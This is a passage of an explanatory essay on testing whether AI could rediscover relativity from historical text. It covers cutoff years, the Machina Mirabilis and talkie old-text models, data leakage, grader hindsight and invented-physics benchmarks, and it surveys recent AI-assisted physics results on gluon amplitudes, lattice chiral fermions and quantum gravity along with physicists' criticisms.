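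### Which year to stop at

The cutoff year determines how much of the theory is left to find. A model trained on text up to the end of 1911 could have learned Einstein's 1907 equivalence principle and Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime. It would still have to connect gravity with geometry and find the field equations, but Einstein would already have made the jump that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. A test of that jump needs training text that stops around 1906.

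| Text ends | Target | Already in the text | Left to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Special relativity | Maxwell's theory of light, Lorentz's shrinking rods | A new concept of time |
| 1906 | General relativity | Special relativity | Equivalence, curved spacetime, field equations |
| 1911 | General relativity | Special relativity, equivalence, four-dimensional spacetime | Curved spacetime, field equations |

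The 1901 version comes from 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese essay that also attributes it to Hassabis. Its writer predicts that any current AI would fail, even with all the physics literature of the time, though the test could refute this. The writer thinks the AI might well notice that Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light disagree, but would try to fix the conflict within the old framework and never question absolute time.

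### Research assistants from the past

Five researchers published a fuller protocol in May 2026. The AI's developers first submit its design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and compiles a dataset of what people knew before it. The testers tell the AI which problems scientists faced at the time. Another group of experts acts as the AI's research assistants. When the AI asks for an experiment's result, they supply it if people of the period had done the experiment or could have done it. If not, the AI can propose a different approach, and the assistants have to get that experiment carried out.

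The run ends when the AI says it has succeeded, gives up, or insists on a wrong answer. To pass, it must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. The five researchers leave open how much time and computing power the AI gets and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

The assistants are a good idea, because choosing what to measure is part of making a discovery. But they could also make the test easier than the original problem. Astronomers in 1911 had the equipment to photograph stars during an eclipse, so an AI could ask how much starlight bends near the Sun and get an answer of about 1.7 arcseconds. Einstein had no such measurement until 1919, and an earlier one would have ruled out his Entwurf theory.

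Einstein would have failed a test that allowed no corrections, because he defended the wrong field equations of the Entwurf theory for two years before he found general relativity. A committee could allow corrections, but it would then have to avoid telling the AI when it was wrong.

Formal equivalence is also a strange standard for special relativity. Lorentz's theory, as Poincaré completed it in 1905, has the same transformation equations as Einstein's and predicts the same measurements, but it keeps an undetectable ether and a true time, which Einstein dropped. A committee that compared only the equations could pass a machine that had reached Lorentz's theory and missed Einstein's conceptual breakthrough. If the committee also required the right concepts, it might reject good physics. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Maxwell first reached his field theory through imaginary mechanical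 vortices. Later physicists dropped the vortices and kept the equations.

Nobody seems to have run the full protocol. The attempts so far use smaller models and simpler procedures.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt, with a model called Machina Mirabilis. According to Hla's model cards, it has 3.29 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Hla first trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on old physics texts, taught it to answer questions, and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that 19th-century physics can't explain.

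According to Science and Technology Daily, the prompts described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also supplied the elevator thought experiment, which is closely related to Einstein's towed box. The aim was for the model to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. It mostly failed. Its answers sounded like old physics books but showed little grasp of how the phenomena were connected. At its best, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta.

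It may be less close than it looks. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes had explained X-rays as a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether, so a model trained on texts from before 1900 could have picked up the phrase there. Einstein's explanation of 1905 also said how much energy each packet of light carries. An electron leaves the metal with an energy of at most

$$E = hf - W$$

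where $f$ is the frequency of the light, $h$ is Planck's constant and $W$ is the energy needed to escape. Brighter light therefore releases more electrons without making them faster. An answer about pulses is real progress only if it accounts for something like this.

Hla also measured progress with a score. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the card for an early version, reports a physics score of 0.58 and better results from a later version. But no such score can show whether the model invented an explanation or repeated one. Reinforcement learning also needs a judge to decide which explanations are good. Any present-day judge, human or machine, has learned about photons and may reward answers that happen to sound modern. The model could then learn to talk about pulses without reading a modern text.

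Some text from after 1900 also leaked into the standard base model's training data, according to the card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a version that Hla retrained on filtered text. Hla trained another model, *GPT-1905*, with the same number of parameters, on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. That text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons, which makes *GPT-1905* a fairer candidate for rediscovering special relativity.

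### A larger model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a 13-billion-parameter model they had trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works from 1930 have entered the public domain in the United States.

It comes too late to test whether a model could rediscover either theory of relativity, since newspapers had made both famous by 1919. The researchers cited Hassabis's question about 1911 as a reason for building such models, and suggested testing them on later advances, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

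They did test whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. The prompt contained several example functions in the programming language Python and asked for a new one. A model got credit if at least one of 100 attempts passed the problem's tests. The old-text models did far worse than models trained on the web, but slowly improved with size.

All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. This success is modest, but it's easier to interpret than the answer about pulses, because whether the program decodes the message doesn't depend on what the reader knows.

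### Too little text, and badly copied

The leading AI systems learned from far more text than survives from before 1911, so any model trained only on that older text starts at a disadvantage. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of their 1930 model on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on average, and removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half the gap.

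Transcription errors probably account for part of the rest. Software has to turn scans of old pages into text, and a model trained on the usual software's output gets only 30 percent of the benefit it would get from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raise this to about 70 percent. Newer software reads the pages better but sometimes inserts modern facts, which harm an Einstein test more than misspellings do.

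The most important texts are also rare. Suppose the papers and textbooks Einstein relied on fill 5,000 pages, or about 2.5 million tokens. They would make up one token in 100,000 of a collection like the one for the 1930 model, and adding more newspapers would lower that share. Most of these texts would be missing from an English collection, since Einstein and Christoffel wrote in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their survey of tensor calculus in French. Levine and colleagues want to add other languages, and estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. They think this would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

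All of this biases the test toward failure. The systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 are far more capable than the original ChatGPT, and it isn't clear that anyone could build an equally capable system from old text alone.

### Later facts that slip in

Leaks of modern knowledge bias the test the other way. An archive may give a book the wrong date, or a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection by looking for telltale phrases, but their model still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Claude, a modern model, also graded its answers during training and held practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, like a web article.

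Even a good filter can let through enough modern text to ruin the test, since a single popular article about curved space might do so. If an archive holds ten million documents, 1 percent of them are modern texts with wrong dates, and the filter catches 99 percent of those, 1,000 modern documents remain.

Later projects have put more work into detecting leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), published in June, introduced TypewriterLM and tested it with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One test measures how surprising the model finds a description of each event, in bits per byte of text. The surprise should go up for events after the cutoff. The other test asks the model about the event, and a correct answer about something after 1913 means that text has leaked in. (A cutoff of 1913 also comes after Einstein and Grossmann's Entwurf theory, so a physics test with this model would have to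 allow for that.)

The surprise test can mislead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840, applied the test to year-by-year histories compiled by later writers. Surprise rose for passages about the years after 1840, but it also rose for models whose training text had no such cutoff. One of these models had trained on a collection that contained one of the test histories, yet it showed the same rise, 1.09, as a model trained on older text. Something other than the cutoff must have made the later passages harder to predict.

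Even a perfect test for leaked knowledge of later events could miss a leaked scientific idea. The training texts might contain nothing about the First World War but still include a later editor's footnote about gravity and geometry.

### Hints in the question

Somebody has to tell the AI what to work on, and the description can contain much of the answer. The five researchers' protocol gives explaining time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, as an example of a suitable question. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it was a prediction of the theory that the AI is supposed to find. The researchers themselves warn against this kind of guidance, so it's evidently easy to give by accident.

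Hla's elevator prompt contains a bigger hint, since Einstein had to think of the falling observer himself. Any success would therefore have been partly due to the prompt. The model failed even with this help, which makes the failure somewhat more telling.

The data can contain hints as well. BACON, a program from the 1980s, became known for rediscovering Kepler's laws. Collins objects in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that BACON was given data that already fitted those laws. Kepler had to use Brahe's observations, which contained errors, and first had to work out where the Earth was.

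Some researchers avoid old text altogether and disguise the discovery. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, and ask modern models to reconstruct the solutions. Relativity is a poor choice for this approach, according to an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026). An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. It first saw the real names, and then the same cases with every name replaced:

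| Choice | Correct with real names | Correct with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Without the names, the model's score on all the cases except relativity fell from 40 out of 48 to 17 out of 48. It still recognized relativity because the formula $1/\sqrt{1-v^2}$ identifies the theory, whatever the speed is called. Each row rests on only 12 trials, or 24 for the invented cases, but the drop is large and indicates that the model had relied mostly on memory rather than judgment.

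### Graders who know how it ended

A grader who knows the right theory can find it in a vague answer. Suppose that a model has no idea what explains the photoelectric effect, but 1 percent of its answers happen to contain a phrase that sounds like a photon. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one such phrase is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If someone reports only the best of many answers, the model will probably look inspired. One safeguard is to count all the attempts. Another is to mix the model's answers with real speculations from the 1890s and have physicists pick out the best without knowing where each came from.

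Knowing the answer can also make graders too strict. A physicist in 1913 might reasonably have preferred Nordström's theory of gravity. An AI that invented that theory from the texts of 1911 would have done something remarkable, but graders looking for general relativity would fail it.

The choice of target has a similar effect. We pick general relativity because it succeeded, and we pick a year when the ideas it needed were available. An AI working on quantum gravity today doesn't know whether the ideas it needs are available, or whether a different problem would lead to the theory sooner. Even the plain question "What theory of gravity fits with special relativity?" is therefore a hint, because it directs the AI to a problem worth years of work, and few physicists in 1911 thought it was.

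### Worlds with other laws

Another way to keep an AI from remembering the answer is to test it on an invented world. The designers choose that world's laws, so no book contains them, and the test can be used on modern models of any size.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested models on three alternative sets of physical laws. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity, $F = mv$, so a cart stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, which models have learned mainly as a mistaken theory. The third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas.

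The AI reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and must state the rules behind them. In a fresh session, it turns its rules into a form that someone else could apply. It then makes numerical predictions about new situations, and then looks for errors in its own work. Two language models grade each stage, and if their grades differ too much, a person decides. A run passes only if the first three stages succeed.

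Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together they passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World, although the pass standard in Decay World was looser. There they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would go up or down, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to real physics. A cart in the world of $F = mv$ illustrates how this can happen. Under a steady push it moves at a steady speed, so in twice the time it goes twice as far. In our world, without friction, it would accelerate and go four times as far. A model that answers "four times" correctly predicts that the distance grows, but gets the amount wrong because it uses our world's law.

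The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In each world, when a run contained an error, the final review reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

When the AI slips back like this, modern knowledge gets in its way, whereas in old-text models it helps the AI cheat. Slipping back seems closer to the situation of Einstein's contemporaries, who were so used to Newton's physics that they kept repairing it. But finding the new law $F = mv$ doesn't require a conceptual breakthrough, because force, mass and velocity mean roughly what they did before. Li, Zheng and colleagues built an artificial world that does require one, and the agents there gave up the old theory much more often than they found the new concept.

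An AI system can do well on its data without finding the law behind them. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model to predict orbits in many imaginary solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model did learn something, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity in it, they found a different law for each solar system, all of them wrong.

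A wrong law could survive if it is tested only over a narrow range. Suppose a planet's distance from its star varies between 0.95 and 1.05 units. Newton's force is proportional to $1/r^2$, and the made-up law $3 - 2r$ matches $1/r^2$ to within 1 percent over that range. At a distance of 2, Newton's law gives a quarter of the force at distance 1, while under the made-up law the star would push the planet away. A program that stays near the original orbit has almost no basis for preferring Newton's law. Shalyt and colleagues make the related point that a black-box predictor can't go through a crisis the way a theory can, because its developers just retrain it when it fails.

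In June, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2026), described Albert, an artificial scientist that uses simulated instruments to explore such worlds. The worlds include simple versions of physics, chemistry, biology and ecology under completely different laws. Albert has to decide what to measure, as in the protocol with research assistants, but here a computer can supply any result instantly.

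Artificial worlds also have a hindsight problem, because their designers guarantee that laws exist and can be found from the available observations. An AI that does well in them has shown that it can solve a puzzle known to have a solution, which is easier than working on one that may have no solution yet.

### What passing and failing would mean

If a model trained on clean text up to 1906 found the principle of equivalence and went on to general relativity, it would refute the claim that a system can't make Einstein's jump from text. With a cutoff of 1911, the same success would be much weaker evidence against that claim, though finding the role of the metric would still be a conceptual breakthrough. With either cutoff, if the model wrote 10,000 theories and a physicist recognized the right one, the physicist would have supplied the judgment that Tao and others think AI lacks. To pass convincingly,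 the model would have to choose one theory itself and explain why.

Failure is harder to interpret. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, since

$$0.97^{100} \approx 5\%$$

and a model that found general relativity in 3 percent of attempts would be astonishing. If the true rate were one in a million, nobody would see a success in any test of this size, although a search with a good verifier could use it.

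Hla's model is small and has trouble reasoning about ordinary physics, so its failure on relativity is weak evidence about larger models and no specific evidence about conceptual jumps. Researchers could check whether size explains the failure by giving a web-trained model of the same size the principle of equivalence and a description of a spinning disc, then asking what happens to the geometry. If that model also fails, despite being trained on modern explanations, the old-text model's failure is what one would expect from a small model.

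A failure to rediscover relativity would be much more informative if the model could already do the physics of its time, such as calculating how clocks run in an accelerating box. No model trained on old texts is close to that. Extra training on mathematical problems with checkable answers might help, since it could strengthen the model's reasoning without teaching it anything about gravity. The developers would have to keep modern geometry out of the problems.

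## What AI has contributed to theoretical physics so far

Models trained on old texts struggle with the physics of their period, but the leading modern models are now very good at solving current physics problems. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected problems that other physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 60 percent of them in preliminary results in September. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 percent. Because the solutions were unpublished, the models couldn't have memorized them, but physicists had already found the questions and shown that they had answers.

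### Two full categories and an empty one

Shalyt and colleagues, who sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories, give examples by people and by AI:

| Category | People | AI, by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors, antennas | Protein folding, weather prediction |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model | A formula for dark matter, formulas for particle scattering |
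| New mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | None |

Like Tao, they think judging ideas is harder than producing them, especially estimating whether an idea will be worth the effort of pursuing it. Good physicists do this partly by instinct and rarely write down how. Training also pushes models toward a field's consensus, whereas Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked against prevailing expectations for years before discovering a new class of superconductors.

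One of the AI entries under new equations is already a search for theories. Physicists usually start from a theory of heavy particles and work out what it implies at low energies. Recent programs go the other way, trying different symmetries and particles until they find theories with the required low-energy behavior. Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive decay shows why the answer isn't unique. It treated four particles as meeting at a point, and physicists later explained this by the exchange of a heavy particle, the W boson. The strength of the decay depends on

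$$\frac{g^2}{M^2}$$

where $g$ is how strongly the W interacts and $M$ is its mass. Doubling both changes nothing, so low-energy data alone can't determine either.

### A formula for dark matter

Symbolic regression is the automated search for a formula that fits data. A program combines variables, constants and operations, varies the formulas that fit best, and penalizes long ones. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, for instance, it might try $a$, $a^2$ and $a\sqrt{a}$, where $a$ is a planet's distance divided by the Earth's. For Jupiter, $a$ is 5.2, and the three formulas give 5.2, 27 and 11.9 years. The last figure matches the length of Jupiter's year, and the formula that gives it, Kepler's third law, fits the other planets too.

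The dark matter formula comes from a 2020 paper by Miles Cranmer and colleagues, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They used a simulated universe in which dark matter gathers into clumps called halos. The system received the halos' positions, velocities and masses and had to predict how dense the matter was around each one.

Searching directly for the whole formula would have been very slow, so the researchers first trained a neural network with two parts. One part calculated how each neighboring halo affected a given halo, and the other turned the sum of those effects into a density. They then used symbolic regression to look for a formula to replace each part separately. For example, there are about $10^{26}$ possible formulas of 20 symbols if each symbol can be any of 20, but searching separately for two formulas of 10 symbols leaves only about $2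 \times 10^{13}$ possibilities in total. In the resulting formula, heavier and closer neighbors count for more.

To test it, Cranmer and colleagues repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and recovered a formula of the same form. On the remaining halos, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula fit slightly less well but was much better at extrapolating, which a physical law needs to do.

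The formula is still a long way from a theory. The simulation already contained the law of gravity, and the program summarized some of that law's consequences with constants fitted to the data. It gave no principle from which the formula could be derived. The researchers chose the variables and split the problem into neighbors and sums, which was probably the cleverest step.

### A formula for gluons

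In early 2026, a language model found a different kind of formula. It concerns gluons, which carry the strong force that holds quarks together. A gluon's helicity is positive if its spin points along its direction of motion and negative if it points the opposite way. Physicists calculate how likely a given collision is from a number called the scattering amplitude. The textbook result was that, in the simplest approximation, this amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity.

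In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Alfredo Guevara and colleagues, including the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger, pointed out that the textbook argument fails if the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. They calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions became enormous. The standard method adds one term for each diagram of how the gluons could interact, and there are 4 diagrams for four gluons, 220 for six and more than ten million for ten.

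The physicists gave their results to GPT-5.2 Pro, which simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then produced a proof in about 12 hours. The physicists checked the formula against a standard procedure that builds each amplitude from smaller ones. They also confirmed that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy goes to zero. In that limit, the amplitude must reduce to the amplitude for the remaining gluons times a known factor.

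This problem suited a machine unusually well because it had small cases to learn from and exact tests for the answer. Human researchers had noticed that a question thought to be settled was still open. The special alignment also can't occur with real momenta in a world with one time dimension, so the formula doesn't predict the result of any laboratory collision.

### From laws to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues claim that AI's contributions to physics are following the history of the subject in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted events in the sky from patterns. In the Metonic cycle, for example, the phases of the moon return to nearly the same dates every 19 years, because 19 years and 235 lunar months both last about 6,940 days. Kepler then found mathematical laws, and Newton found principles from which those laws follow. AI began in the middle of this sequence, with programs like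 BACON that looked for equations. Its best-known later successes are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather, and neither gives an explicit law. If this trend continued, AI would become very good at prediction but might never propose a serious theory of quantum gravity.

This seems right as a description of where the money and attention went up to about 2025. Shalyt and colleagues attribute it to incentives and present it as a broad trend with exceptions. A weather service, for example, needs to forecast tomorrow's rainfall, not discover a new principle. Some subjects may also have no simple law to find. Physicists have often been able to describe one scale of size or energy at a time. Where the scales can't be separated, as with electrons in some materials, a prediction that no one can explain may be the best anyone can do.

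But language models don't fit the trend well. The gluon result is an explicit formula with a proof. The two most ambitious proposals of the autumn are also explicit mathematics, and at least one has a long proof that AI largely wrote. The trend seems to have changed direction during 2026, though the change hasn't yet reached the third category.

### Putting the Standard Model on a lattice

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists mostly calculate with it by treating interactions as small corrections, which doesn't work for quantities such as the proton's mass. For the strong force, they can instead replace spacetime with a grid of points, called a lattice, and calculate directly. Nobody had managed this for the whole Standard Model, so in a sense the theory lacked a complete definition. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral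 fermions* (Craig, 2026), an October preprint that OpenAI publicized in November, proposes such a definition.

The trouble comes from the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. On a lattice with spacing $a$, a particle's momentum $p$ enters the equations as

$$\frac{\sin(ap)}{a}$$

For small $p$ this is almost exactly $p$, as it should be. But it is also zero at $p = \pi/a$, so a wave that changes sign from each point to the next looks like a second massless particle. In four dimensions there are 16 such particles where there should be one, and the unwanted ones include right-handed partners for the left-handed particle. In the 1990s Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to remove the extras, but their method requires choosing a phase, which is an angle, for every configuration of the force fields. These choices must be consistent. If the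 phase has changed by 10 degrees after the fields vary and return to where they started, one configuration has two phases and the definition fails.

Martin Lüscher solved this for theories like electromagnetism by gradually shrinking the field to zero. The method breaks down for the weak and strong forces, whose fields have an extra term that depends on the square of the potential. Suppose the usual term is 10 and the extra term is −10, so the field is zero. Halving the potential changes them to 5 and −2.5, and the field becomes 2.5. Craig's alternative keeps the potential at full size and compares the lattice with finer ones, at a third of the spacing, a ninth and so on. The proof shows that the corrections from all these comparisons add up to a consistent choice of phase.

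This works only for certain collections of particles. One condition is that the cubes of a certain charge add up to zero. Craig starts with a set of 15 particles, divided into a group of ten and a group of five, that contains one generation of the Standard Model. The cubes add up to −6 for the group of ten and 6 for the group of five, so the set meets this condition.

Craig had the strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every required case, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). He revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and Astra then led the detailed proof. Craig calls both the model and the experts essential, and particularly credits Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir for their questions throughout the project. Craig leads the particle theory group at the University of California,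 Santa Barbara, and was also a visiting scientist at OpenAI.

There are three checks on the result. Lean accepted a formal version of the mathematics, though AI agents reviewed whether the formal statements match the written ones. A similar construction in two dimensions let Craig and Astra compare specific values directly. A second derivation, which takes the main steps in roughly the opposite order, led to an equivalent result. Craig considers this last check perhaps the most convincing, because much can go wrong in physics besides faulty deduction.

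The proposal aims to define a theory that physicists already use, so it makes no new predictions. In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Craig calls it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Nobody has shown that the lattice theory becomes the intended one as the spacing shrinks to zero, or that it satisfies reflection positivity, a condition that normally guarantees sensible quantum probabilities. If someone closes these gaps, the proposal will be a major result about an existing theory. It belongs in one of Shalyt and colleagues' first two categories.

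### Quantum gravity from light cones

A more ambitious proposal followed a month later. In quantum theory fields fluctuate, so the geometry of spacetime should fluctuate too. When physicists treat those fluctuations as small ripples on a fixed background, their calculations produce infinities that they can't remove in the usual way. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, tries to quantize gravity without a fixed background. Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford and, according to VentureBeat, a researcher at OpenAI.

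The basic unit is a causal diamond, the region that signals from one event can reach and from which signals can still reach a later event. Two cones of light rays enclose it. In general relativity, starting data must satisfy certain constraint equations. On a light cone, one can solve these equations and describe the gravitational field by two free functions along each ray, plus some data where the cones meet. Chandrasekaran turns these into quantum quantities, then joins neighboring diamonds by adding up the possible states on their shared boundary.

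The paper claims that these sums are finite, including one for a pair of gravitons (quanta of gravity) that appear and disappear. The usual expansion in powers of Newton's constant gives an infinite answer for the same process. A simple integral shows how both can be true:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{dx}{(1+x)(1+gx)} = \frac{\ln(1/g)}{1-g}$$

For $g = 0.01$ this is about 4.65. Expanding in powers of $g$ before integrating produces an infinity, because the first term is then the integral of $1/(1+x)$, which grows without limit.

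Chandrasekaran also recovers the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area of its horizon, and a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. At low energies, the paper derives Einstein's equations with their first quantum correction. One would want these results from a quantum theory of gravity, but none is a new, testable prediction. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the radiation that fills space, so measuring its entropy is not feasible. The theory also leaves out matter.

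It is hard to tell how much of this came from the AI. The acknowledgments credit "back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra for several of the calculations and proofs, but don't specify which. The collaboration lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens. Chandrasekaran reportedly described his part as choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging the answers. The source is a Brazilian news report, relayed in a summary that Claude wrote for *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog atdotde. If this is accurate, Chandrasekaran supplied what Zahavy and Tao think AI lacks.

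### What physicists made of it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared the paper, and some people online called it a theory of everything. Physicists were much less enthusiastic. The most detailed criticism is *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* by Oppenheim (2026), a physicist at University College London who works on a rival approach. Oppenheim calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but thinks the paper doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity.

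Oppenheim first objects to the whole approach of starting with a classical theory and making its variables quantum. In quantum mechanics, the result of multiplying position $q$ and momentum $p$ depends on their order, so one classical theory can lead to many quantum ones. For example, the classical quantity $q^2p^2$ could become $qp^2q$ or the average of $q^2p^2$ and $p^2q^2$, which differ by $\hbar^2$, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. Solving the constraints before making the theory quantum involves further choices, and Oppenheim expects the results to depend on them.

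He then applies three tests that he thinks any candidate theory should pass: it should give the right black hole entropy by counting microscopic states, keep general relativity's freedom to use any coordinates, and reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small. By his account, the paper gets the entropy from an older argument without counting states, and assumes the freedom of coordinates as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms. The derivation of Einstein's equations uses a quantum operator for energy that the paper never constructs. He also says the proof that a diamond has finitely many independent states is circular. That would be a serious flaw, because the entropy result depends on that proof.

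Science and Technology Daily collected other reactions to the paper. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, saw no substantial progress. Hontas Farmer of Chicago State University said that some of the ideas overlap with earlier work and that the paper makes no new testable prediction. Nirmalya Kajuri, a theoretical physicist and science writer, thought the paper made some progress without solving the problem, and doubted that a similar paper would have attracted so much attention before AI.

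Several of the critics also used AI. Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each. Of 21 obstacles, they found that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hadn't checked every detail. The blogger at atdotde, who had skimmed the paper and discussed it with Claude, concluded that important issues remain. These checks are weaker than the one in Lean, which settled within a day whether the Riemann proof was correct. A list of obstacles can show where an argument is missing, but an AI referee can misread a paper, and nobody has a program that can verify the referee's conclusions.

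Oppenheim expects many more papers like this one. His three tests would help sort them, but people have to apply the tests, and a false theory could pass all three. Shalyt and colleagues would like to automate some of this work with a system that would take provisional axioms, derive their consequences, and revise the axioms when it found a contradiction or a conflict with data.

Even if every gap in Chandrasekaran's argument were filled, it would be debatable whether the theory belonged in the third category. It would be a historic achievement, but its framework would be largely inherited, because it applies known methods for making a theory quantum to the variables and equations of general relativity. A machine might reach quantum gravity this way without inventing new concepts, if a theory of this kind can describe nature.

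### Is physics itself the bottleneck?

People haven't filled the third category recently either. Physicists completed the main structure of the Standard Model in the 1970s, and nobody has since produced a confirmed successor to it or to general relativity. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 confirmed a prediction from 1964. Perhaps no simple, testable theories are left to find, or the theories that remain are beyond the reach of experiment. In that case, we can learn little about AI from the empty category.

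Quantum gravity is extremely hard to test experimentally. Its effects should become strong in particle collisions at around $10^{19}$ billion electronvolts, about $10^{15}$ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. That collider is 27 kilometers around, and one that reached the required energy with the same magnets would be roughly 2,500 light-years around, even ignoring the energy that the particles would radiate away. Cleverer experiments might find indirect effects, but a program that generated a thousand consistent theories of quantum gravity would have little data with which to choose among them. Physicists already can't decide between several approaches, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, so they may not need more candidates.

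The objection works less well for the rest of fundamental physics, which has plenty of unexplained data. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity but don't know what it is. Experiments showed in 1998 that neutrinos change from one type to another, so they must have mass, which the original Standard Model didn't include. Even without new data, physicists can work from the conflict between general relativity and quantum theory, much as Einstein started from a similar conflict. The main difference is that Einstein could test his answer against Mercury's orbit.

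Shalyt and colleagues think it is too early to declare the end of theoretical physics, and suggest using AI to test whether it has ended. If a system could find simple theories in artificial worlds, or rediscover relativity from old texts, but still found nothing new about the real world, the obstacle would probably lie in nature rather than in the AI. Today's systems have done neither, so their failure to produce a new framework isn't yet evidence about nature. It isn't very strong evidence about AI either, since systems able to solve most of Raju's problems have existed for only a few months.

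If the objection is right, it also weakens the optimists' case. A self-improving AI with Einstein's judgment might still be unable to show that its theory was true until someone built an instrument to test it.
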